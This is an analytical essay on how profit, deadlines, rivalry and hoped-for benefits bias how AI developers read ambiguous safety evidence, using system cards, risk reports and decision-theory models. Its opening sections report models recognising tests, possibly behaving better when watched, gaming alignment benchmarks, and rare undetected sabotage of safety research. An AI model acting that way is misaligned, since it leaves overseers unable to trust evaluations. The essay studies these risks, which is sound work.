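# Incentives to read ambiguous AI safety evidence optimistically

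## Ambiguous safety evidence and the four incentives

Developers of advanced AI models test them for danger and publish conclusions about the risk. Much of the evidence is ambiguous, either because a dangerous system would produce it nearly as often as a safe one or because experts disagree about how often each would. Many of the people who interpret it have a conflict of interest, because they are supposed to judge the risk impartially but work for an organisation that gains from a reassuring answer. They may therefore read the evidence optimistically, putting the risk lower than the evidence warrants. They may do so through motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to reach a wanted conclusion, usually without knowing it. Four incentives could encourage optimistic readings: military advantage, profit, early release and expected benefit to society.

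Other industries face similar pressures, but AI has less settled science to counter them. Cotra (2026) wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but Cotra thinks it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game the benchmarks.

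### What an unclear result looks like

In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with a system card, a document describing the tests of the model. It had given early versions to Apollo Research, an outside organisation that looks for misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour the developer did not intend. Apollo found nothing egregious, but the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, and a model that recognises a test may behave better. Apollo judged that it could learn little without substantial further experiments, which it expected to take significant time, and gave no formal assessment. In its agreed summary, Apollo said the testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

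The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested an early version over three working days and saw no sabotage of safety research. The model mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for two predecessors, but it was better at recognizing tests. When the institute asked it directly which of two conversations was a test, it chose correctly 80% of the time, compared with 62% and 72% for the predecessors. The institute added that a model might sabotage research extremely rarely, or wait until it was confident that nobody would catch it. Three days of testing could easily miss either kind of sabotage.

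Models now commonly recognise when they are being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models a mix of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. The chance that a model rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing. It is less clear whether models act on this recognition. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, so such behaviour is possible. It may be uncommon, since Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they remark on being in a test.

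A developer can shift its emphasis on such results within a week. When OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, it stated that the model was better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the new model had drawn roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the old one. Six days later, OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should weigh it alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. The change log for that day lists a fuller account of what the existing results could support, but no worse results.

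Scores close to a line cause a different sort of trouble. A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. One of Anthropic's is the ability to take over the entire job of a junior researcher who works for the company only remotely. Crossing it obliges Anthropic to make a positive case that it has reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals. No single test measures that ability, so the company uses stand-ins, and some of the results fall awkwardly:

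- On 45 hard software problems, which serve a lower checkpoint, Opus 4.6 solved 21.24 on average. The pass mark was 22.5.
- On a task of speeding up low-level code, Anthropic equated a 300-fold gain with about forty hours of human work. The model reached 190-fold with the company's standard scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) and 427-fold with an experimental one.

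Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the research threshold, but placed it in a "gray zone where clean rule-out is difficult". In June 2026 Anthropic judged that a later model, Claude Mythos 5, had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

Most of the automated tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the decision about its research ability rested mainly on a survey of sixteen technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher, given three months of improvements to its scaffold and tools. Eleven thought it unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought it already could. Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the higher answers, several of whom had given answers to other questions that were inconsistent with this one. It reported that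 each had either had a different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic on reflection, and its headline result was 0 of 16. Even a true 0 of 16 is weak evidence, because if 17% of all staff disagreed, a random sample of sixteen would include none of them about one time in twenty.

Anthropic used the same survey in its risk report of February 2026. A risk report is a developer's published assessment of the catastrophic risk from its own models, and this one rated the risk from automated research as very low. METR reviewed the report as a third-party evaluator, meaning an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety claims. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) pointed out that the lowest answer option was "unlikely", defined as anything under 50%. A researcher who put the chance at 40% would therefore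 have given the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%. One of the five staff had also never directly answered the question. Still, a reading can be optimistic even when its conclusion is true, and METR agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a dangerous field.

Outside review also has limits. Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of METR's review, but did not use it. The developers covered in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had no such right, but METR cautioned that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

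Some developers also write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 resembles one. Its numbered claims cover what to expect given experience with earlier models, what the alignment assessment found, and why the model could not have undermined that assessment. A clean result would show little if the model could fool the assessment, so the argument depends on a judgement about how well the tests can detect problems.

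### How much a passed test is worth

A small calculation shows how much that judgement matters. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous before any test, and a safe model passes 95% of the time. Among 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe, and 855 of the safe ones pass. The chance that a passing model is dangerous then depends on how many of the 100 dangerous ones also pass.

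| Dangerous models that pass | Dangerous models among all that pass | Risk after a pass | Risk after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 of 945 | 9.5% | 18% |
| 50% | 50 of 905 | 5.5% | 53% |
| 10% | 10 of 865 | 1.2% | 67% |

In general, if *q* is the pass rate of dangerous models, the risk after a pass is 0.1*q* / (0.1*q* + 0.9 × 0.95). The test result is the same in every row, but the risk varies by a factor of about eight depending on how powerful the test is judged to be. Two analysts could report risks of 9.5% and 1.2% from the same clean transcript, both with correct arithmetic.

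Researchers have to estimate *q*. A hospital can measure how often a blood test misses a disease by testing patients known to have the disease. AI researchers can train a model to misbehave and check whether a safety test catches it, but they must then judge how closely that model resembles one that began misbehaving without being deliberately trained to.

Readers can use the column for failed tests to check whether someone is interpreting results consistently. Someone who rates the test as strong after a pass has to rate it as strong after a fail, and a fail on a strong test would put the risk at two-thirds. Calling a test decisive when the model passes and unrealistic when it fails is a typical sign of motivated reasoning, although one instance proves little because some tests really are unrealistic.

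### Who feels the four incentives

Military advantage matters most to governments and armed forces that want a capability before a rival has it, and to the contractors who sell to them. A finding of danger delays them, while a rival may not stop to investigate.

Profit is an incentive for investors, executives, and employees who hold equity. Cotra compares them with scientists outside the companies, who would also suffer from a catastrophic loss of control but stand to gain much less from going faster.

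The incentive to release early is strongest for product teams with a launch date. It overlaps with the profit incentive but also affects people who own no shares, and it can leave evidence ambiguous because there is too little time to resolve it. Apollo's missing experiments are an example. Anthropic also disclosed in the system card that its staff, under time pressure, had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the infrastructure used to evaluate it. The company did not consider this a significant risk for that model, but warned that as timelines stay compressed, teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand.

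Expected benefit to society gives some people a reason to read ambiguous safety evidence optimistically. Some think that AI will cure diseases and that every month of delay harms people. Others believe that a careful developer must stay in the lead because a careless one would otherwise take its place. This incentive is hard to police because it need not involve money, and disclosure forms cover only financial interests such as shareholdings. A single employee can be influenced by equity, a deadline and the hope of curing cancer at the same time.

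### Bias, lies, omissions and mistakes

Suppose a developer announces a risk of 1.2% when the defensible figure was 5.5%. This could be motivated reasoning, where an analyst who wanted the release to go ahead overrated the arguments for the test's power and may sincerely believe the lower number. It could be lying, where the analyst believes 5.5% but writes 1.2%. It could be selective disclosure, where the company says nothing false but publishes only the favourable evidence and withholds the rest, such as transcripts in which the model guessed that it was being tested. Or it could be honest error, since an analyst with no preference either way can also misjudge a test.

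Deliberate misreporting, motivated reasoning and honest error can look identical from outside. An audit with access to the raw files may expose a lie or an omission, but it helps less when the analyst believes the figure. Honest errors should fall on both sides of the truth, so a pattern across many cases is stronger evidence than any single case. In Anthropic's survey, the miscounted answer favoured the company, and only the staff whose answers implied higher risk received follow-up messages. This is consistent with motivated reasoning, but also with a slip and a sensible wish to clear up odd answers. METR, which saw summaries of the exchanges, had no reason to expect that they had put strong pressure on anyone. Anthropic had itself published the original split of eleven, three and two, which does not suggest concealment. Developers also sometimes revise their assessments in an inconvenient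 direction. By September 2026 Anthropic had raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about model behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations, a reason it had already discussed in its August risk report.

A company harmed by false alarms and a public harmed by missed dangers can reasonably demand different amounts of evidence. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk, and the consequences of each error affect how much evidence to demand. Bias begins when the consequences of an alarm change someone's estimate of how likely the danger is.

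### Why anyone would deploy a doubtful system

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gave a systematic account of how incentives affect release. He asked why decision-makers would ever deploy a system that would later seek power in unintended ways. He did not expect them to deploy obviously broken systems. Developers who cannot give house-cleaning robots the right objectives, for example, will probably fail to make profitable robots rather than release ones that kill cats. He worried about systems that are useful and behave well in testing, either because they are deceptive or because the tests never reached the conditions that would trigger power-seeking.

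He divides the decision to deploy into what the decision-makers believe about the system's alignment and which costs and benefits they count if it is aligned or misaligned. Their beliefs depend on how hard they have looked, how closely deployment resembles the tests, whether the system is deceiving them, what past failures have taught them, and how well they reason in general. The benefits of deployment he lists include profit, power for the company or for a country and its allies, help with social problems, keeping up with competitors, and stopping someone else from deploying first. These correspond roughly to the four incentives. He also lists prestige and the thrill of discovery, which fall outside them. Some of the benefits arrive even if the system is misaligned, since it may earn money or design vaccines for a while before anything goes wrong.

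Carlsmith also acknowledges that "many incentives" favour safety. Unreliable products fail in the market, and harmful ones bring lawsuits, regulation and lost reputation. He puts the direct cost to Boeing of the 737 MAX crashes at about $20 billion, with tens of billions more in cancelled orders. A large enough failure would hurt the decision-makers and their families, and some decision-makers also care about strangers. He notes that drug companies compete hard without a race to the bottom on safety, possibly because liability, regulation and market forces have raised the minimum standard.

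But he also points out that much of the harm would fall on other people, as with carbon emissions, and that competition can lead a developer to accept risks it would otherwise refuse. A cautious company might even release a system that fails its own standards because it expects a rival's system to be worse. When many developers decide separately, a few overconfident ones are enough for something to go wrong.

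In Carlsmith's diagram of the decision, the estimated probability of misalignment determines how much weight the costs and benefits receive, but no arrow runs from the benefits back to the probability. He describes the scheme as a toy model, and its entry for how well people reason could include such an influence. If the benefits do lower the estimate, they also weaken the incentives for caution, because a manager who has come to believe that a system is safe does not expect the lawsuit or the cancelled orders and has no reason to delay to avoid them.

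## Theory of how incentives reach beliefs

The benefits of releasing a system can legitimately affect the decision to release it without changing anyone's estimate of the danger. Philosophers of science worked out how in the mid-twentieth century. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, pointed out that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. He argued that the strength required depends on how serious a mistake would be. Declaring that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison requires better evidence than declaring that a batch of belt buckles is sound. He wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever consciously considered the question.

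### A rule for deploying under uncertainty

*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) recounts how Carl Hempel, the philosopher who introduced the term inductive risk, treated accepting a hypothesis as a decision with four possible outcomes: a scientist can accept a truth, accept a falsehood, reject a truth or reject a falsehood. Scientists have to put a value on each outcome before they can say how much evidence is enough.

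The same reasoning gives a simple rule for releasing an AI system. Let *p* be the chance that the system is dangerous, *B* the benefit of deploying a safe one and *C* the loss from deploying a dangerous one, and let holding back be worth zero. Deployment is then worth (1 − *p*)*B* − *pC* on average, which is positive when

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *C*).

If *B* is 1 and *C* is 49, the limit is 2%. If *B* rises to 10 and *C* stays the same, the limit is 17%. Analysts could derive a risk of 9.5%, 5.5% or 1.2% from one clean test. Only the 1.2% estimate would permit release under the 2% limit, but all three would under the 17% limit. A developer that wants to release can therefore argue that the benefit is ten times larger or come to believe that the test was a strong one. Outsiders can easily see and dispute a claim about the benefit, but a generous judgement about the test is much harder to spot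 because it looks like ordinary technical opinion.

The limit also depends on whose losses the rule counts. A company that counts only a tenth of the loss, because the rest would fall on other people, arrives at the same 17% limit without misjudging *p*. Carlsmith's point about harm to outsiders works this way. The rule also leaves out the option of waiting, which is valuable whenever another test could move *p* across the limit.

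Rudner argued that scientists who only report a probability still have to decide how much evidence is enough, because reporting it means accepting the hypothesis that it is the right probability. If he is right, evaluators can't avoid that decision by reporting *p* and leaving somebody else to compare it with the limit. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, thinks critics were right to fault his argument, but she defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers.

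Douglas gives a more practical reason. The philosopher Ernan McMullin had argued that the people who apply science, rather than scientists, should weigh the consequences of error. Douglas answers that the public treats scientists' statements as authoritative, and that by the time scientists have a conclusion to report, they have already taken many risks of error, most of which policy makers never hear about.

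Her main example is a study of dioxin that Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. Pathologists have examined its slides of female rat livers at least three times, for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980 and for the paper industry in 1990, and they counted a different number of tumours each time. The seven experts of 1990 used a new classification meant to make diagnosis clearer, but they still disagreed and decided by majority vote. Maine then relaxed its dioxin rules. Pathologists will tend to understate the danger if they call every borderline growth harmless, and to overstate it if they call every one malignant.

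Scientists also disagreed about what the counts meant. The rats on the lowest dose did not have significantly more tumours than the undosed rats. Some scientists took this as evidence of a safe threshold. Others replied that with fifty rats per dose, the study could not have detected a 1% increase. Countries that assumed a threshold set dioxin limits about a hundred times higher than those that did not, such as the United States.

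### What the benefit may not do

Douglas says values play a direct role when they are the reason for a choice, as when researchers refuse to experiment on people without their consent. She accepts this role in the choice of research problems, methods and applications. When scientists decide what is true, she allows values only an indirect role, through the consequences of being wrong. Wanting a claim to be true is not a reason to believe it. In the deployment rule, a larger *B* can therefore justify openly raising the limit, but not lowering *p*.

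Her own examples complicate this, because the consequences of error also bear on borderline judgements that go into *p*, such as whether a strange transcript counts as sabotage. If a missed danger is 49 times as bad as a missed release, this reasoning favours counting such transcripts as sabotage. A developer that wanted to use it to call them harmless would have to argue that false alarms are the worse mistake, and then apply that view to every model. It should also publish its convention for borderline cases. Otherwise an analyst may round *p* up for safety, and a manager may then compare it with a limit that already includes the same caution.

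Kevin Elliott, another philosopher of science, doubts that the distinction can accomplish this much. According to his *Direct and Indirect Roles for Values in Science*, Douglas later held that values of any sort may influence scientific reasoning as long as their role is indirect. Those values would include a company's interest in profit. In *Douglas on values* (2013), Elliott objected that the distinction is ambiguous and that both interpretations have weaknesses.

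In the deployment rule, *B* is both the intended benefit of a correct release and the loss from wrongly holding a safe system back. If "indirect" means "through the consequences of error", the same sum of money counts as direct under the first description and indirect under the second. A clearer distinction is based on how the analyst uses the value. Analysts may use it to help decide how much evidence is enough, but not as evidence. This distinction is harder to enforce, because an outsider sees only the final figure and cannot tell how the analyst used the value to reach it.

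### Beliefs that are pleasant to hold

The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only if they can construct a justification that seems reasonable. Ambiguous evidence makes such a justification easier to construct. It is hard to find a reassuring explanation for a model that openly sabotages its tests, but much easier to find one for a model that behaves well and remarks that it is in a test.

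Economists have tried to explain why people would distort their own beliefs, given that false beliefs lead to bad decisions. Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, start from the idea that people enjoy good prospects in advance. Someone who expects to be rich is happier today. They define a person's well-being over *T* periods as

*W* = E[(1/*T*) × the sum over all periods of Ê(*U*)].

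Here *U* is the person's lifetime utility. Ê is the average under the person's possibly biased probabilities, and E is the average under the true ones. Biased beliefs raise the expected utility that the person enjoys along the way but lead to worse choices, and the best beliefs balance these two effects.

Brunnermeier and Parker find that the pleasure of some optimism usually outweighs the harm from the worse choices it causes. A small departure from the best choice does very little harm, whereas even a slight bias toward optimism is pleasant. Suppose that a bias of size *b* brings a pleasure of *gb* and a harm of *kb*². The best bias is then *g*/(2*k*), which is above zero whenever optimism is pleasant at all. If errors become twice as harmful, the best bias halves. In their account, people do not calculate any of this. The process is unconscious, and people do not know that their beliefs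 are biased.

A release decision differs from this smooth example because it is a yes-or-no choice. A small bias does no harm if *p* is far from the limit, but it causes the full expected loss if it moves *p* across the limit. The bias is also restrained only by the harm to the believer, and an employee of the developer would bear only a small part of the total harm. Brunnermeier and Parker cite an older model by George Akerlof and William Dickens that closely resembles this case. In that model, workers in a hazardous industry play down the danger to avoid living in fear, and may then fail to invest in safety equipment.

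Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, asks when this kind of denial spreads through a firm. The members of a group work on a joint project and receive a piece of news about its value that everyone can see. If the news is bad, each member can face it and stop working, or bury it and carry on. With no discounting of the future, the gain from burying it is

*s* × *r* × [(θH − θL) + (1 − α)λθL] − [*k* − (1 + *s*)αθL] − *m*.

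The symbols mean the following:

- θH and θL are the value of the project after good and bad news.
- α is the weight of a member's own effort in that member's payoff, and 1 − α is the weight of everyone else's.
- *s* is how much the member cares about feeling hopeful now.
- *r* is how strongly a member who has buried the news believes that it was good.
- λ is the share of colleagues who face the bad news.
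- *k* is the cost of effort, and *m* is any cost of the denial itself, such as stress.

The part before the first minus sign outside the brackets is the comfort the member gets from believing in the project. The rest of the formula subtracts the loss from working on a project that should have been dropped and the burden of denial.

Denial is contagious if θL is negative, because colleagues who carry on after bad news then do damage, which makes the truth worse and gives each member a stronger reason to deny it. If θL is positive, colleagues who carry on still do some good. That makes the truth easier to bear, so denial by some members weakens the others' reason to deny it.

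The effect can be strong enough for the same people with the same evidence to settle into either realism or denial. Suppose θH is 5, θL is −5, α is one half, *k* is 1, *m* is 0 and *s* is two-thirds, with good news 80% likely in advance. A member then loses 0.17 by denying bad news if everyone else faces it, but gains 0.17 by denying it if everyone else does too. Bénabou shows that either outcome can occur when the chance of bad news times (θH − θL) is less than (1 − α) × (−θL). In this example, the two sides are 2 and 2.5.

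He expects the problem to be worst in enterprises whose technology is new and complex and which are usually profitable but have a small chance of disaster, especially if members cannot easily leave because their pensions, skills or reputations depend on the firm. Frontier AI developers fit this description fairly well. He adds that subordinates in a hierarchy tend to adopt their leaders' realism or denial.

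Bénabou knew of no formal study of motivated belief across a whole firm, but he cites evidence from the 2008 financial crisis. Managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the bubble than lawyers and analysts outside the business, which suggests that they believed in what they were selling. Analysts at the banks understood fairly well what would happen to the securities if house prices fell (*C* in the deployment rule), but they put the probability of a fall (*p*) much too low.

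All four incentives can work in this way, because a cure for cancer, a fortune, a launch that goes ahead and a lead over a military rival are all pleasant to expect. People with a stake should therefore estimate lower risks than people without one who read the same evidence. The gap should widen as the evidence becomes more ambiguous, and narrow if an error would harm the assessors themselves. If researchers assigned stakes at random and the estimates did not differ, that would be strong evidence against the theory. If the gap appeared in public statements but not in private estimates, the cause would be misreporting. The theory also implies that an assessor who gains from alarm should tend to estimate higher risks.

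People who sell their conclusions should presumably distort them more for more money, while a modest stake might be enough to create a sincere bias. Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, asked economists and members of the US public how far a consulting fee would lower their trust in a paper. A fee of $10,000 lowered it by 37% and a fee of $1 million by 44%. Barrios and colleagues think this small difference fits motivated reasoning better than the sale of results. But the survey measured readers' suspicions, and readers may be wrong about how researchers behave.

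### Choosing among tests

Published evidence can mislead even when every individual judgement is sound. Suppose a developer runs five independent tests on a dangerous model, and each test has a 20% chance of missing the danger. The chance that all five miss it is 0.03%, but the chance that at least one does is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). A developer that reports only clean results will therefore usually have at least one to report, even though the model is dangerous.

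This misleads readers more if they don't know about the other four tests. Suppose a model has a 10% prior chance of being dangerous and, as before, a safe model passes any one test 95% of the time. A reader who thinks the developer ran one test will put the risk after a pass at 2.3%. A reader who knows the developer ran five and would have published any pass should put it at 7%. If the risk limit for release is 2%, neither reader would release the model, but the first would think it a close call.

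This can happen without anyone hiding anything. Safety tests of AI systems often break, so engineers have good reasons to rerun them. But if they look for bugs after every failure and not after a pass, they will discard more unfavorable results than favorable ones. A dangerous model that passes one run in five would need five runs, on average, to pass once. Anthropic's follow-up to its staff survey was one-sided in the same way, since it covered only the answers that implied higher risk. Douglas notes that scientists in every field must decide whether to discard data as unreliable, and that each decision carries a risk of error.

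The 67% figure assumes that the tests err independently. If a model passes because it recognises tests in general, all five may share a blind spot. In the extreme case, the model would pass all five or fail all five, and the chance of at least one clean result would stay at 20%. The developer would then gain nothing by choosing among the tests, but five clean results would also be no stronger evidence of safety than one.

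A deadline encourages this kind of selection because it gives people a reason to stop at the first satisfactory result. Profit encourages it too, and military secrecy can prevent outsiders from learning how many tests were run. The hope of benefiting society seems less important, although someone who thinks a failed test was unrealistic may rerun it with a clear conscience.

If selection is occurring, published results should look better than the complete set, and the difference should shrink when the developer chooses its tests in advance. Engineers should also rerun failures more often than passes, so a full log showing equal rerun rates would be good evidence against selection. Medical research offers some indirect support for selection. Barrios and colleagues pooled reviews of medical research and found that the odds of reporting significant results were 22.4 times as high for industry-sponsored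 observational studies as for other observational studies. The difference was much smaller in randomised trials, where researchers typically have less freedom to choose an analysis after seeing the data. Motivated reasoning would also produce this pattern, so the pattern can't be used to distinguish between the two explanations.

### The most optimistic developer goes first

Even if every developer in a group estimates the risk without bias, the one that acts may have underestimated it. Estimates always contain some error, and the developer with the lowest estimate is the most likely to act on it. If five developers make independent estimates with normally distributed errors, the lowest will be on average 1.16 standard deviations below the true risk.

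Suppose the true risk of a type of system is 4%, the highest acceptable risk is 2%, and developers' independent estimates of the risk have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Each developer has a 16% chance of estimating the risk to be below the limit. With five developers, the chance that at least one does so is 58%, and the lowest estimate averages about 1.7%. The system will probably be released, even though the typical developer correctly thinks it is too dangerous.

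Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named and analysed this problem. In their model, *N* agents consider an initiative whose true value is *V*. Each observes *V* plus a random error and goes ahead if the result is positive. If *V* is negative, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − F(−*V*)^*N*, where F(−*V*) is the chance that one agent's error is too small to make the initiative look good. As *N* grows, the chance that someone goes ahead rises towards certainty, unless errors have an upper limit. The curse does not affect good initiatives in the same way, because the world misses out only if every agent is too cautious.

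The agents in the model care only about the common good, so the curse is especially relevant to the incentive of social benefit. A developer that wants to help the world is no less exposed to it than one that wants money. Selfish motives and individual bias add to the risk. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) noted in an earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse*, that optimism bias separately raises the risk of a mistaken release. Even if everyone leans towards pessimism, the chance that somebody goes ahead grows with the number of agents, provided that large enough errors are possible.

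A developer can correct for the curse without talking to anyone by estimating how dangerous the system would probably be if every other developer had judged it too risky, and using that figure instead of its first estimate. Under one set of assumptions, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that a lone agent should act on any positive estimate of an action's value. With two agents, each should wait for an estimate at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and with four, at least one standard deviation.

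They also raise an objection to their own advice. Many people who did the world good, such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, acted against the opinion of their peers. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse may once have offset too much deference to authority. An online essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, defends unilateral action in general. The objection is weaker for releases that nobody can undo, because a single mistake could outweigh many successes.

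The assumption that errors are independent is a more serious weakness of the model when applied to AI. Developers read the same papers, hire from each other and use similar tests, so they probably make similar errors. The lowest of five similar estimates will not be much lower than the rest. This similarity does not make the estimates more accurate, though, since the developers may all be wrong in the same way.

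If the curse operates, the developer that releases first should have had a lower estimate of the risk than its competitors, and later evidence should usually raise that estimate. Researchers could check this if developers recorded their estimates before each release. Evidence that first movers were as well calibrated as their competitors, or that they estimated the same risk but valued the benefits more, would count against the theory.

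### Racing with open eyes

Competition can make developers less careful even when they know exactly how much danger they are creating. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *x* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety level, wins the race. The winner's AI works with probability *x* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *x*.

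A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The solution is easiest to follow when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same *x* and have a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *xe*, so the gain per unit of safety is *xe*/μ. The price is a greater chance of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which comes to 1/*n* per unit. The teams stop cutting when the two are equal, at

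*x* = μ / (*en*),

or at full safety if this exceeds 1. Safety therefore falls as enmity or the number of teams rises. It is higher when μ is large, because skill then matters more than corner-cutting. The formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
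| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

The model is too stylised for these figures to be forecasts, as the 0% shows. The direction of the effects is more interesting, particularly the effect of information about capabilities. A leading team that knows its lead is small has to cut safety to stay ahead, whereas teams that know nothing about capabilities have less reason to. Armstrong and colleagues do not consider what would happen if teams shared evidence about danger, which might well make them more careful.

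Military advantage fits the model best, because enmity between states can be high. Armstrong and colleagues mention that enmity could exceed 1 if a team would rather see a disaster than a rival's victory, but they leave that case aside. Profit and early release also fit in markets where the first company takes most of the reward. An altruistic developer can also join the race if it thinks a rival's AI would be bad for the world. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer-run version of the pressure, in which those who agree to hand work over to AI eventually replace those who refuse.

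In the race model, each team knows its own *x* and accepts the danger because losing would be worse. No team misreads evidence, so the model explains a lack of caution better than it explains optimistic beliefs. But a lack of caution can lead to optimistic beliefs. A team that cuts its testing gets results that are more ambiguous, and it may also want to feel that it acted responsibly. Brunnermeier and Parker mention several models in which people adjust their beliefs to fit choices they have already made.

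The race model predicts that developers will shorten tests or weaken safeguards when a rival draws close, and restore them when the rival falls behind. If developers regularly delayed releases while a rival was just behind them, that would be evidence against the model. The risks that developers report while a rival is close can show whether their beliefs have changed too. A developer that has only become less cautious would admit that the risk is 9.5% and say that it must release anyway. If it reports 1.2% on the same evidence, competition has affected its estimate or its honesty, and the race model does not account for either.

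## Controlled experiments on people and on AI models

If incentives bias how people read evidence, people with a stake in the conclusion should judge the same evidence differently from people without one. This is hard to check inside AI companies because people choose where they work. Someone who already thinks AI is fairly safe is more likely to join a company that builds it, so staff with low risk estimates may have held them before they joined. Experimenters avoid this by giving everyone the same evidence and assigning the stake at random.

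Experimenters do not need to know the right answer either. Spamann (2019), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, pointed out that if opposing sides make systematically different predictions from the same file, at least one side must be wrong, though the comparison does not show which. A stake can even improve one side's predictions by offsetting an error that side would otherwise have made.

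### One case file, two sides

The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein ran a well-known series of these experiments in the 1990s. Pairs of students negotiated a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and both read the same 27 pages of testimony and background. They had 30 minutes to settle, and legal fees rose every five minutes. If they failed, they received the award set by a judge who had read the same file. Before bargaining, each student guessed the judge's award, which was $30,560, and earned a small reward for a close guess.

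Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, ran one version of this experiment with 98 MBA students. In pairs given no special instructions, the motorcyclists guessed an award averaging $21,783 more than the drivers did, a gap of about 70% of the real award. This optimism was costly for the 35% of these pairs that failed to settle and paid the maximum in fees.

An earlier version tested whether being assigned a side changes how people read the file or only how hard they bargain. Some students learned their role before they opened the file, and others only after they had read it and guessed the award, according to Autor's (2006) lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. The experimenters expected people to find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to revise an unbiased estimate they had already made. Consistent with this, about 28% of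 the pairs who knew their roles first failed to settle, compared with 6% of those who learned them afterwards.

The effect may be much smaller than those figures suggest. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) reports a replication of the experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs who knew their roles first again settled less often, but the difference was substantially smaller. A Bayesian analysis, which compares how well rival hypotheses explain the data, favoured the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner nevertheless described the replication as successful, which is a fairly generous reading of a mixed result.

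Hippel and Hoeppner also found that the students' self-serving weighting of the legal arguments accounted for the whole effect of knowing the role early. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) also attributes the bias to selective evaluation of information, meaning that people give too much weight to the arguments that help them.

Another part of the 1997 experiment supports the same explanation. Babcock and colleagues asked half of the students to list the weaknesses in their own case before guessing. The gap between the two sides fell to $4,676, and only 4% of pairs failed to settle. The sample was small, so the true reduction in the gap could plausibly be anywhere from about $3,000 to $31,000. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had no effect. They expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

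More information may not make people's judgments less self-serving. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, found that giving negotiators more background on a dispute made their views of a fair outcome more self-serving. More background gives each side more arguments to choose from, and a long system card does the same for its readers.

### Arguing for a side without gaining from it

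People can become biased towards a side even when they have nothing to gain from its victory. Spamann held a mock Supreme Court hearing of an insider-trading case in his classes at two American law schools. He randomly assigned 391 students to argue for the government, argue for the defendant or act as a judge, and afterwards asked them who would win. More than half of the government's lawyers predicted a government victory, compared with fewer than a fifth of the defendant's lawyers. The difference was 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of 11. The student judges fell in between.

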